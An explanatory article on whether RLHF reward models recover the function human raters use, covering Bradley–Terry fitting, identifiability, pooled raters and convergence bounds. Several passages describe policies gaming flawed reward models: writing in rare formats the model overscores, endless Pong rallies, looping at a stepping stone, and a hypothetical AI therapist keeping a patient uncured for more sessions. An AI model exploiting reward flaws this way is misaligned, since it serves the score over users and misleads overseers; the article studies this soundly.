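# Does a Learned Reward Model Recover the Function Humans Use to Give Feedback?

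## What is a reward model, and what would an exact match with the rater mean?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs according to how highly people would rate them. Developers train it on human feedback, then train the AI system, called the policy, to earn high scores from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the policy is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the reward model takes in the text of a prompt and a response and returns one number for the pair (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

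The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes data on people's preferences as a proxy for that formula. People can usually say which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either one or explained their choice in general terms.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Researchers had for years learned reward functions from human ratings in small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to deep neural networks, training policies to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to maximise the reward predicted by a separate network. In the second, software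 sent a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and the person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The third trained the reward network to fit all the choices collected so far. Contractors took three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed.

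*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, with labelers picking the best of four continuations. The version that later work mostly builds on comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. They began by fine-tuning GPT-3 on sample answers from about 40 contractors, which gave them a starting model. From there the procedure had four steps:

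1. The model generates several responses to the same prompt.
2. A labeler ranks between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response.
3. The researchers take a copy of the starting model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the pairs. Their data covered about 33,000 prompts.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy. The policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty.

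The KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as its output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, in which further training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality of the outputs falls.

In 2025 and 2026 developers use automatic checks alongside reward models for this work. When a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code, developers often use the program's result as the reward and need no learned model. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, first tried such checks alone and got a model that mixed languages in its answers. They therefore used checked rewards in the early stages and added supervised and preference-based training at the end, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*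 (2026). The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division, with rule-based checkers for logic and code and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks without a checkable answer. That reward model reasons in text before it estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. Other developers have a language model grade responses against a written rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

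*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends using a checkable task wherever possible, because a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can find. The guide also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even in mathematics, a fixed rule can miss correct answers, since a correct proof or formula can take many forms. Learned reward models therefore remain in use mainly where nobody has an independent way to check them.

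### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn scores from choices, training needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

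Suppose the reward model gives one output a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the predicted chance that the rater picks the first output is 0.73. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the choice the rater made. If the rater picks the first output, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the second, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

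The average loss over many comparisons is lowest when the predicted chances equal the actual frequencies. If raters pick the first output 73% of the time, the best gap is 1 and the average loss is 0.58. No model can do better on that pair, because the raters are divided. If they pick the first output 90% of the time, the best gap is 2.2.

The size of a gap therefore reflects how consistently raters choose one output over another, which can differ from how much better that output is. If a spelling mistake leads 95% of raters to choose the other answer, the gap is 2.9, while a dangerous dosage that leads only 60% of them to do so produces a gap of 0.4.

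The scores have no natural zero. Outputs with scores of 102 and 101 lead to the same prediction as outputs with scores of 2 and 1, so we cannot use the data to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting their scores so that the contractors' sample answers averaged zero.

Real raters need not behave as the formula requires. It implies that they almost never make mistakes when one output is far better than the other, which Christiano and colleagues thought unrealistic. They assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of preferring either output never exceeds 95%. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to the usual practice of adding up the reward within each clip. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends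 before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the summed reward favours the first, though most people would presumably prefer the second. In their data from a simple grid-based game, a model based on the quality of the decisions in each clip predicted people's choices better than one based on summed reward.

### The rater, the ratings and the policy

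For example, a man on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, might ask a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for his back pain. One answer is a warm, confident yes. Another is a warning that the combination can harm the kidneys, with a suggestion that he ask a pharmacist about an alternative. The rater is a contractor with no medical training and two minutes to spend.

The intended criterion is what the rater would want if they were fully informed and made no mistakes. The cautious answer is clearly better by that criterion.

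The rating rule is the function the rater uses to turn what they see into feedback, including any errors they make. This rater cannot check the pharmacology and relies on tone, so they mistakenly pick the reassuring answer 73% of the time.

The learned reward model is the network trained to fit such choices. It may reproduce the rater's preference for confident answers. It may instead reward something that correlated with confidence in the training examples, such as the absence of the word "pharmacist", in which case its scores will not match the rater's preferences when a confident answer contains that word.

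The last of these is whatever the trained policy ends up pursuing. Training strengthens habits that raise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, but this objective doesn't determine how the trained policy will respond to a question unlike any in training. For example, a habit of reassuring people and a habit of writing whatever the reward model scores highly could produce the same responses to every training prompt.

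A reward model can differ from the ratings it is trained on, and those ratings can differ from what the raters want. Better fitting can narrow the first gap but not the second, because the network is fitted to the ratings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a version of the second gap in their own project, where labelers had to guess what the author of each prompt meant. They also told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those two were what the researchers really cared about.

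### Four senses of "match"

If the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the rating rule has its own scores, and a reward model could match the rule in several ways. The table gives invented scores for four answers to the ibuprofen question, one of which is in a format that rarely appears in the feedback data.

| Answer | Rater's own score | Equal up to a constant | Same ordering | Same best answer | Same on familiar answers only |
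|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rambling | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rambling, in a rare format | −3 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 8 |

In the most demanding sense of an exact match, the reward model's scores equal the rater's up to a constant. Both then give the same predicted preferences and the same best policy, with or without a KL penalty. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

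A reward model with the same ordering ranks all outputs as the rater does but can get the distances between their scores wrong. In the table, it predicts that the rater will prefer the reassuring answer to the cautious one more than 99.9% of the time, when the true figure is 73%. This error doesn't matter for a policy that writes one response and faces no penalty, because the same answer still ranks first. With a KL penalty, the distances affect which policy is best. Suppose the starting model gives only those two answers, equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy under the rater's scores then gives the reassuring answer 73% of the time, while the best policy under the reward model's scores gives it almost always.

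Two functions can also share a best policy and differ on nearly everything else. Knox and colleagues treat reward functions as equivalent when the same policies are optimal for both. This standard is sensible if training reaches the optimum, but a policy that falls short could still learn to ramble where the rater would prefer caution.

The remaining sense, which training directly aims at, is making the same predictions on the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of inputs on which people gave feedback. The loss is an average over that distribution, so an error on a rare input barely affects it. Suppose the rare format turns up in one comparison in 10,000, against the reassuring answer, and the rater rejects it. The reward model in the last column incurs a loss of about 6 on that comparison, which raises its average by 0.0006. That is too small to notice beside an unavoidable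 loss of several tenths. Yet this model has the wrong ordering and the wrong best answer. A policy that maximises its score will write in the rare format every time, because the policy picks its own outputs and isn't limited by the frequencies in the feedback data.

Lukas calls this an error-regret mismatch in a post on the forum LessWrong about a 2025 conference paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available one, measured by the function one cares about. The post's example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to favour refusals of dangerous requests, but has seen almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. It could score those answers highly with almost no increase in training error. The paper also proves that if every possible input has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough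 average error guarantees low regret. But the tolerable error shrinks with the probability of the rarest input, which is tiny for a language model. These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can have low error, but not how often training produces one.

This has happened, at least in a small system. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true objective. In the game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless repetitive rallies. To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons as the policy changed. Ouyang and colleagues could likewise repeat their steps, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained against a reward model.

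The usual test of a reward model, accuracy on comparisons held back from training, covers only familiar inputs. It also checks only which of two outputs scores higher, not by how much. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labelers who had supplied training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but the best accuracy a model could reach depends on how their disagreements were spread across the pairs. If the disagreements all came from toss-up pairs, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be right about 73% of the time; if every pair was equally contested, it would be right about 84% of the time. So even on familiar prompts, the reward models may have been close to the raters' rule or more than ten percentage points short of it.

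One remaining question is whether training recovers the rating rule, and in which of these senses. The answer depends partly on what even unlimited feedback could determine. The other is whether recovering the rule would be enough. A perfect copy would lead the man with the bad back to take his ibuprofen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has claimed that a sufficiently capable system would be deadly even if it had learned its raters' judgements perfectly.

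## Could unlimited feedback determine the rater's function?

Suppose a rater compares outputs as many times as anyone likes, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the network fits the resulting frequencies without error. Training then recovers the rater's scores up to an added constant. Turning the formula around converts each frequency into a difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) )

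A rater who picks the reassuring ibuprofen answer over the cautious one 73% of the time must score it one point higher. If they also pick the cautious answer over the rambling one 73% of the time, the reassuring answer must score two points above the rambling one, even if nobody has compared those two directly. The comparisons only need to link all the outputs in a chain. Fixing the score of one output then determines all the others.

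The constant is harmless when a chatbot writes one response to each prompt, because every possible response gains the same amount. It can change which policy is best when the policy affects how many scores it collects. Knox and colleagues describe a grid game in which the player loses one point per step until reaching a goal. The best policy is to go straight to the goal. Adding two points to every step makes each step earn one point, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. A rater who compares clips of equal length by their total reward would make the same choices under both versions. A chatbot could have a similar problem if its training added up a score for every turn and it could prolong the conversation.

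### What different kinds of feedback leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what other kinds of feedback leave undetermined. They treat two reward functions as indistinguishable if both would produce the same feedback, however much was collected. They then ask whether the two functions would also lead to the same policy, in which case the ambiguity doesn't matter for training a policy. The table gives their main results for multi-step tasks. An episode is one complete run of a task.

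| Unlimited feedback of this kind | Changes to the reward function that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The exact total reward of every episode | Moving reward between earlier and later steps; any change to steps that no episode reaches |
| Bradley–Terry choices between clips of any length, including an empty clip | Any change to impossible steps |
| Bradley–Terry choices between whole episodes | Moving reward between steps; adding the same amount to every episode's total; any change to steps that no episode reaches |
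| Error-free choices between clips | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; any change to impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of single-step rewards |
| Error-free choices between gambles over episodes | Moving reward between steps; adding the same amount to every episode's total; multiplying all rewards by a positive number; any change to steps that no episode reaches |

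Moving reward between steps means, for example, giving a robot five points when it picks up a cup and taking them back when it puts the cup down or the episode ends. The totals stay the same, and so does the best policy. (This ignores discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) The second row has no added constant because an empty clip has a total of zero by definition, so comparing other clips with it fixes the zero point.

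A rater who makes Bradley–Terry errors reveals more than one who makes none, because the error rate shows how far apart two outputs are in value, while error-free choices show only their order. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a policy can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the policy should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the policy should decline. But an error-free rater who compares outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases. A Bradley–Terry rater would mistakenly prefer safety to winning about 12 times in 100,000 when the prize is 9, and about twice in 100,000 when it is 11. Unlimited data would reveal that difference, but hardly any real dataset could.

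Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the errors. If people are inconsistent in some other way, the frequencies still contain information about distances, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong distances.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the aim is to find the best policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are the main exception, because of cases like the gamble. The ambiguities matter more if the environment changes, because steps that never occurred during rating may become possible, and their learned rewards could be anything. The problem is worse when the feedback is behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y equally often. Someone who values X at 10 and Y at 0 will act just like someone who values X at 0 and Y at 10. If the action later leads to X 90% of the time, it is worth 9 to the first person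 and 1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner relying on behaviour alone can end up with arbitrary average rewards for every action whose consequences have changed.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

When raters compare clips of behaviour, the fit also depends on what they judge the clips by. Knox and colleagues propose regret as an alternative to summed reward. A clip's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available at the time.

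They call a model of raters identifiable if every reward function that best fits the model's choices has the same optimal policies as the true reward function. This is the "same best answer" sense of a match. The policies must match for any true reward function and any clip length, when the model generates unlimited choices between all possible pairs of clips.

Under the regret model, unlimited choices reveal the optimal actions in every situation. A clip has zero regret exactly when all its decisions are optimal, and raters choose such a clip over one with a suboptimal decision more than half the time. Enough choices therefore show which clips contain only optimal decisions. The proof holds whether or not raters make errors, and it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula.

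Even unlimited feedback based on summed reward fails to determine the rater's function when choices are error-free, as the gamble shows, or when episodes can vary in length, as in the grid game. It also fails when clips last a single step and nobody knows how heavily the rater discounts later rewards, because a one-step clip contains no later rewards to discount.

The result for regret rests on the demanding assumption that raters can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely where raters lack expertise. The contractor judging advice about ibuprofen is an example.

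Their human data gives regret some support. They taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game, expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices between clips. Guessing at random would give an average loss of 0.69 on these choices. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so both left much of the variation unexplained. When the researchers trained on about 180 choices or more, both models always produced a nearly optimal policy. With smaller samples, regret did so more often. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without them.

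How people judge can also change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move raters towards whichever model the learning algorithm assumed. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward worked well, as did training them to judge by one or the other. Rewording the question alone had a significant effect only in some settings. When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, training towards one of the models no longer worked, possibly because the session was tiring. So a person may have no single rating rule. Unlimited feedback would recover the rule that person follows with a particular set of instructions, and a new interface might produce a different one.

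The choice between summed reward and regret matters little for most chatbots because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, feedback on language models usually concerns a single response, which largely removes the difference. The regret of a single response is the best available score minus the response's score. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the best available score cancels out, leaving only the difference in reward. The choice matters more when raters judge part of a longer task, such as a few steps of an attempt to fix software.

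### Mistaking a means for an end

Longer tasks also make it hard to tell whether the rater values something for itself or for what it leads to, even if the rater makes good judgements and the network predicts them perfectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, begin with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same either way, but an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

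Marklund and colleagues model raters as judging a clip by the rewards within it plus the value of where it ends, meaning the reward the raters expect to follow from there. The learning algorithm is based on the usual assumption that only the rewards within the clip affect the judgment. They prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the situations. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

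They show how bad the result can be in a world with three states. A policy spends most of its time in a waiting state, and its attempts to leave succeed occasionally. When one succeeds, the policy moves to a stepping stone, where it loses one point per step. It can stay there or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state. The following numbers use a success rate of one in 15 and a reward of 20.

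| State | True reward per step | Value, compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

A sensible rater would much rather see the policy at the stepping stone than still waiting, because the goal is one step away. The learned reward therefore gives 16.8 points for every step spent there. Going round the circuit averages a learned reward of about 2.1 per step, so the policy that maximizes it stays at the stepping stone forever. That policy's true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, whereas going round the circuit would earn 1.1.

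With these numbers, a learned reward that blends 13% value with 87% true reward is enough to make the policy stop. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value, some version of this world produces the same failure. They expect similar failures where the real goal is hard to revisit and some low-reward step towards it is easy to repeat, but they have proved this only for their example.

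They describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with learned rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the trained policy climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist treating a patient who washes their hands compulsively. A human therapist would get the patient to hold off for a minute, then for longer and longer. A policy rewarded for each sign of progress might keep producing one-minute successes, since a cured patient would need no more sessions.

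In these cases the rater has made a sound judgment about which situation is better, but training has treated it as a measure of how much each moment is worth. This mistake affects systems that are scored at every stage of a long task, but not a chatbot that writes a single response, because nothing comes after the response for the rater to anticipate.

### Small errors in the assumed rater

Nobody has an exact model of how people give feedback, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward function or a useless one. The answer can depend on how consistent the raters are. Christiano and colleagues change the Bradley–Terry model slightly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This doesn't change which output scores higher, but it can greatly change the gap between the scores. If raters prefer one output 73% of the time, the gap is 1.0 under the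 standard model and 1.1 under the modified one. At 94%, the gaps are 2.8 and 4.5. At 95%, the gap is 2.9 under the standard model and infinite under the modified one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for a related kind of feedback, in which a person performs a task and an algorithm infers the reward from their actions. They assumed that with a correct model of the person, the data would determine a single reward function. This assumption let them separate the effect of a wrong model from the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe.

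Hong and colleagues first show that, for any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, such as steering, a small error in the assumed model of the person can lead the algorithm to infer a badly wrong reward. They construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, in every situation and under every possible reward. The squared error in the reward inferred from this person's demonstrations can still exceed half the largest value possible. The person is unusually likely to choose exactly the actions in the dataset. This preference covers such a narrow range around each action that the overall probabilities barely change, but the algorithm is given only those actions, so it infers the wrong reward. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, since a real person's quirks would have to match the data by coincidence.

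Their second result rules out such spikes. Suppose that for every action, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards as the reward parameters vary, by at least some fixed amount c. Mathematicians call this strong log-concavity. If both the real person and the assumed model satisfy it, then on average:

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. When c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.01 limits the average squared error to at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves that limit. The guarantee becomes weak when c is small.

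The condition roughly means that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, even though it sounds natural.

Their experiments had better results than the worst case. The researchers simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, focused too much on the near future, or were still learning the task. In grid games and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate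 these players and blended it with a model that assumed near-perfect play. The inferred reward became more accurate as they increased the imitation's share of the blend.

This is good evidence that better models of people can help, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers already had the behaviour they were trying to approximate. Someone modelling real raters has to work out what kind of mistakes they make, and the raters' choices alone may not be enough to show this. A later section discusses that problem, along with raters who see only part of what happened.

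### Many raters, one score

The discussion so far has assumed a single rater, but Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons from dozens of contractors. A standard reward model doesn't take the rater's identity as an input, so it can give only one score to an output that people disagree about.

Suppose 100 students use a chatbot for help with college applications. Response A offers essay tips, and response B explains the Pell Grant, a US award for students from low-income families. Sixty students gain 1 unit of benefit from A and nothing from B. The other 40 gain 5 units from B and nothing from A. If each student always picks the response that helps them, they choose A in 60% of the comparisons, and A's fitted score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But giving everyone B would produce 200 units of benefit, compared with 60 for A.

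More data would not help. If the 60 students each gained 5 units from A and the 40 each gained only 1 from B, every choice would be the same, but A would now be better by 300 units to 40. The Pell Grant example comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which proves that no algorithm learning from unlimited comparisons of this kind can always rank outputs by their average benefit unless it knows more about who made each choice.

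Their proof, like the example, assumes that each rater chooses without error. If the students were inconsistent in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, with their benefits as scores, the 60 would pick A only 73% of the time and the 40 would almost always pick B. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores would favour B by 0.24. The scores would partly reflect how much the students cared, because those who cared less would make more errors. But once the 40 almost always pick B, a stronger preference barely changes the scores. If B were worth 50 units to each of them, it would lead by only 0.25.

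Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, but also the instructions the rater was following or a passing mood, so a single person's ratings can contain hidden context too. The researchers prove that if people compare all pairs of outputs equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives.

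Under this rule, the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. For example, we can add response C, a muddled explanation of the Pell Grant. All 100 students prefer the clear explanation to the muddled one, but the 40 who prefer the clear explanation to the essay tips also prefer the muddled one to the tips. The tips win 60% of their comparisons with each explanation. The clear explanation wins 40% of its comparisons with the tips and 100% with the muddled explanation, an average of 70%. The reward model now scores the clear explanation 0.30 above the tips, although no student has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the tips.

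The fitted scores now predict that the tips will beat the clear explanation 42% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. No other scores would fit all the comparisons either. In an extreme case, known as Condorcet's paradox, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each of those majorities is two-thirds, the best-fitting model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that each will win half of its comparisons with either of the others. The group's choice frequencies are definite, but no function that scores each response separately can reproduce them.

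Pooling does less harm when disagreement resembles random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual benefits vary around the average independently and in the same way for each output. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because the grant matters a great deal to a minority and very little to everyone else. Average benefit isn't always the right standard, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters may also have a reason to exaggerate or misreport their preferences, as voters do in elections that use the Borda count.

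They also tested hidden context in a public dataset of chatbot conversations. For half the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. A standard reward model was trained on both halves, with no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. On pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce something harmful, it scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

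As a partial remedy, they trained reward models to give each response a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or applied different standards. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the failure rate to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method doesn't require records of which instruction each rater followed, but someone still has to decide that a wide range should count against a response.

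## Does gradient descent find that function from a finite dataset?

Developers fit reward models to finite datasets by gradient descent, which starts from some set of network weights and repeatedly makes small changes calculated to lower the loss. Even if unlimited feedback would identify the rater's function, a real dataset may contain too few comparisons to do so, or comparisons that are too similar. Many functions then fit the data about equally well, and the details of training determine which one the developer gets.

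### What a convergence guarantee promises

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that limits how far an estimate can be from the truth after a given amount of data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove one for a simplified reward model. They describe each response by a list of d numbers, called features, which could come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The rater's score is a weighted sum of these features, the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training only has to learn the weights. Write w* for the rater's weights and ŵ for the weights that best fit n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

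‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square difference, over the training pairs, between the score gap under the fitted weights and the gap under the rater's weights. The theorem's bound on this error grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of comparisons, halving when the comparisons quadruple. The constant C grows roughly exponentially with the range of possible scores, because a rater almost never picks a far worse response, and only such mistakes reveal how much worse it is.

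This measure of error leaves out anything that the training pairs don't test. If two features always rise together in the data, their weights can both be wrong without changing the measured error, as long as the two mistakes cancel. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only in the directions that the data cover.

### Correctness and length

Suppose a rater gives two points for a correct answer and none for length, measured as the number of paragraphs after the first. Every training pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and the correct answer is always one paragraph longer. The rater's scores for the two answers differ by two points, so the rater picks the correct answer 88% of the time.

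The reward model has one weight for correctness and another for each unit of length. On every training pair, the reward gap it predicts is the sum of the two weights, so it predicts the rater's choice frequencies perfectly whenever the weights add to 2. The rater's own weights, 2 and 0, meet that condition, but so do 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. With more comparisons of the same kind, we could estimate the sum more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it belongs to correctness and how much to length.

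Gradient descent starting from zero divides it equally between the two weights. At first the model predicts the correct answer will win 50% of the time, which is 38 percentage points too low. Raising either weight would improve the prediction by the same amount, so each step changes both equally. With a step size of 1, both weights go to 0.38, then 0.58, then 0.70, and eventually settle at 1. The predicted frequency is then 88%, and the average loss is 0.37, the same as the rater's own function would achieve.

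The reward model gives 3 points to a wrong answer of length 3 and 1 point to a correct answer of length 0. The rater would give them 0 and 2. The model predicts that the rater will choose the wrong answer 88% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. Zhu and colleagues' measure still gives this model an error of zero, because one weight is a point too high and the other a point too low, and the errors cancel on every training pair.

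Different starting weights lead to different results. Since each step changes both weights equally, the difference between them stays the same throughout training.

| Starting weights (correctness, length) | Final weights | Score of the long, wrong answer | Score of the short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
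| 1, −1 | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

All four models fit the training data equally well. Only a developer who happened to start with the correctness weight two points above the length weight would recover the rater's function.

Adding pairs in which both answers have the same length can help, but a few may not be enough. Suppose the dataset contains 990 of the original pairs and ten of equal length. The original pairs determine the sum of the weights fairly well, but only the ten new ones determine the correctness weight on its own. The short, correct answer outscores the long, wrong one only if that weight is above 1.5, which requires the rater to pick the correct answer in at least nine of the ten. A rater who picks the correct answer 88% of the time on average will pick it fewer than nine times in about a third of such datasets. With 100 equal-length pairs, the chance of scoring the long, wrong answer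 higher falls to about 3%.

Gradient descent also learns slowly from rare kinds of pairs. When such pairs make up 1% of the data, it corrects the balance between the weights about 400 times more slowly than it corrects their sum, so training could end long before the ten pairs have much effect. Standard practice is to go through the comparisons only once, although Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues found in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that further passes can help.

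Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which the policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 however many comparisons are collected. The rater scores four possible outputs at −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two worst outputs. The other is between the outputs worth −1 and 0, and the rater has a 27% chance of picking the worse one. The two worst outputs share a feature that the others lack, so this single mistake gives the feature a positive weight and ranks one of these two outputs highest. Zhu and colleagues propose a cautious alternative, which judges each policy by the least favourable weights that the data still allow. In this example its regret shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, but its general guarantee requires the data to cover the best output well.

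### Guarantees for neural networks

These results assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to nonlinear models, but the extended bound has a term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they left open how to remove it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains why the existing theory of neural-network classifiers doesn't directly apply to reward models. A reward model must score both responses with the same network and predict the choice from the difference in scores, while the general theory allows the predicted probability to be any function of the pair.

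Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound that does shrink. It concerns the regret of a policy that always picks the top-scoring response, on prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. With N comparisons, the limit on regret falls in proportion to

N^( −β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)) )

In this formula, d is the number of input dimensions and β measures how smoothly the rater's score varies with the input. The value of α, between 0 and 1, is higher when the best response is rarely close to a tie with another. Clear preferences help because small errors in the scores are then less likely to change which response ranks first.

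The bound falls very slowly with the number of comparisons when the input has many dimensions. When d = 10 and β = 1 (roughly, the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the input), halving the bound takes about 69 billion times as many comparisons if α is 0, and about 4,000 times as many if α is close to 1. Representations of text have far more than ten dimensions. Since reward models learn a good deal from tens of thousands of comparisons, the real problem must be much easier than the worst case the theorem allows. The theorem shows that learning eventually succeeds, but it gives almost no information about datasets of realistic size. It also applies to the network in a given class that fits the data best, and gradient descent may stop at a different one.

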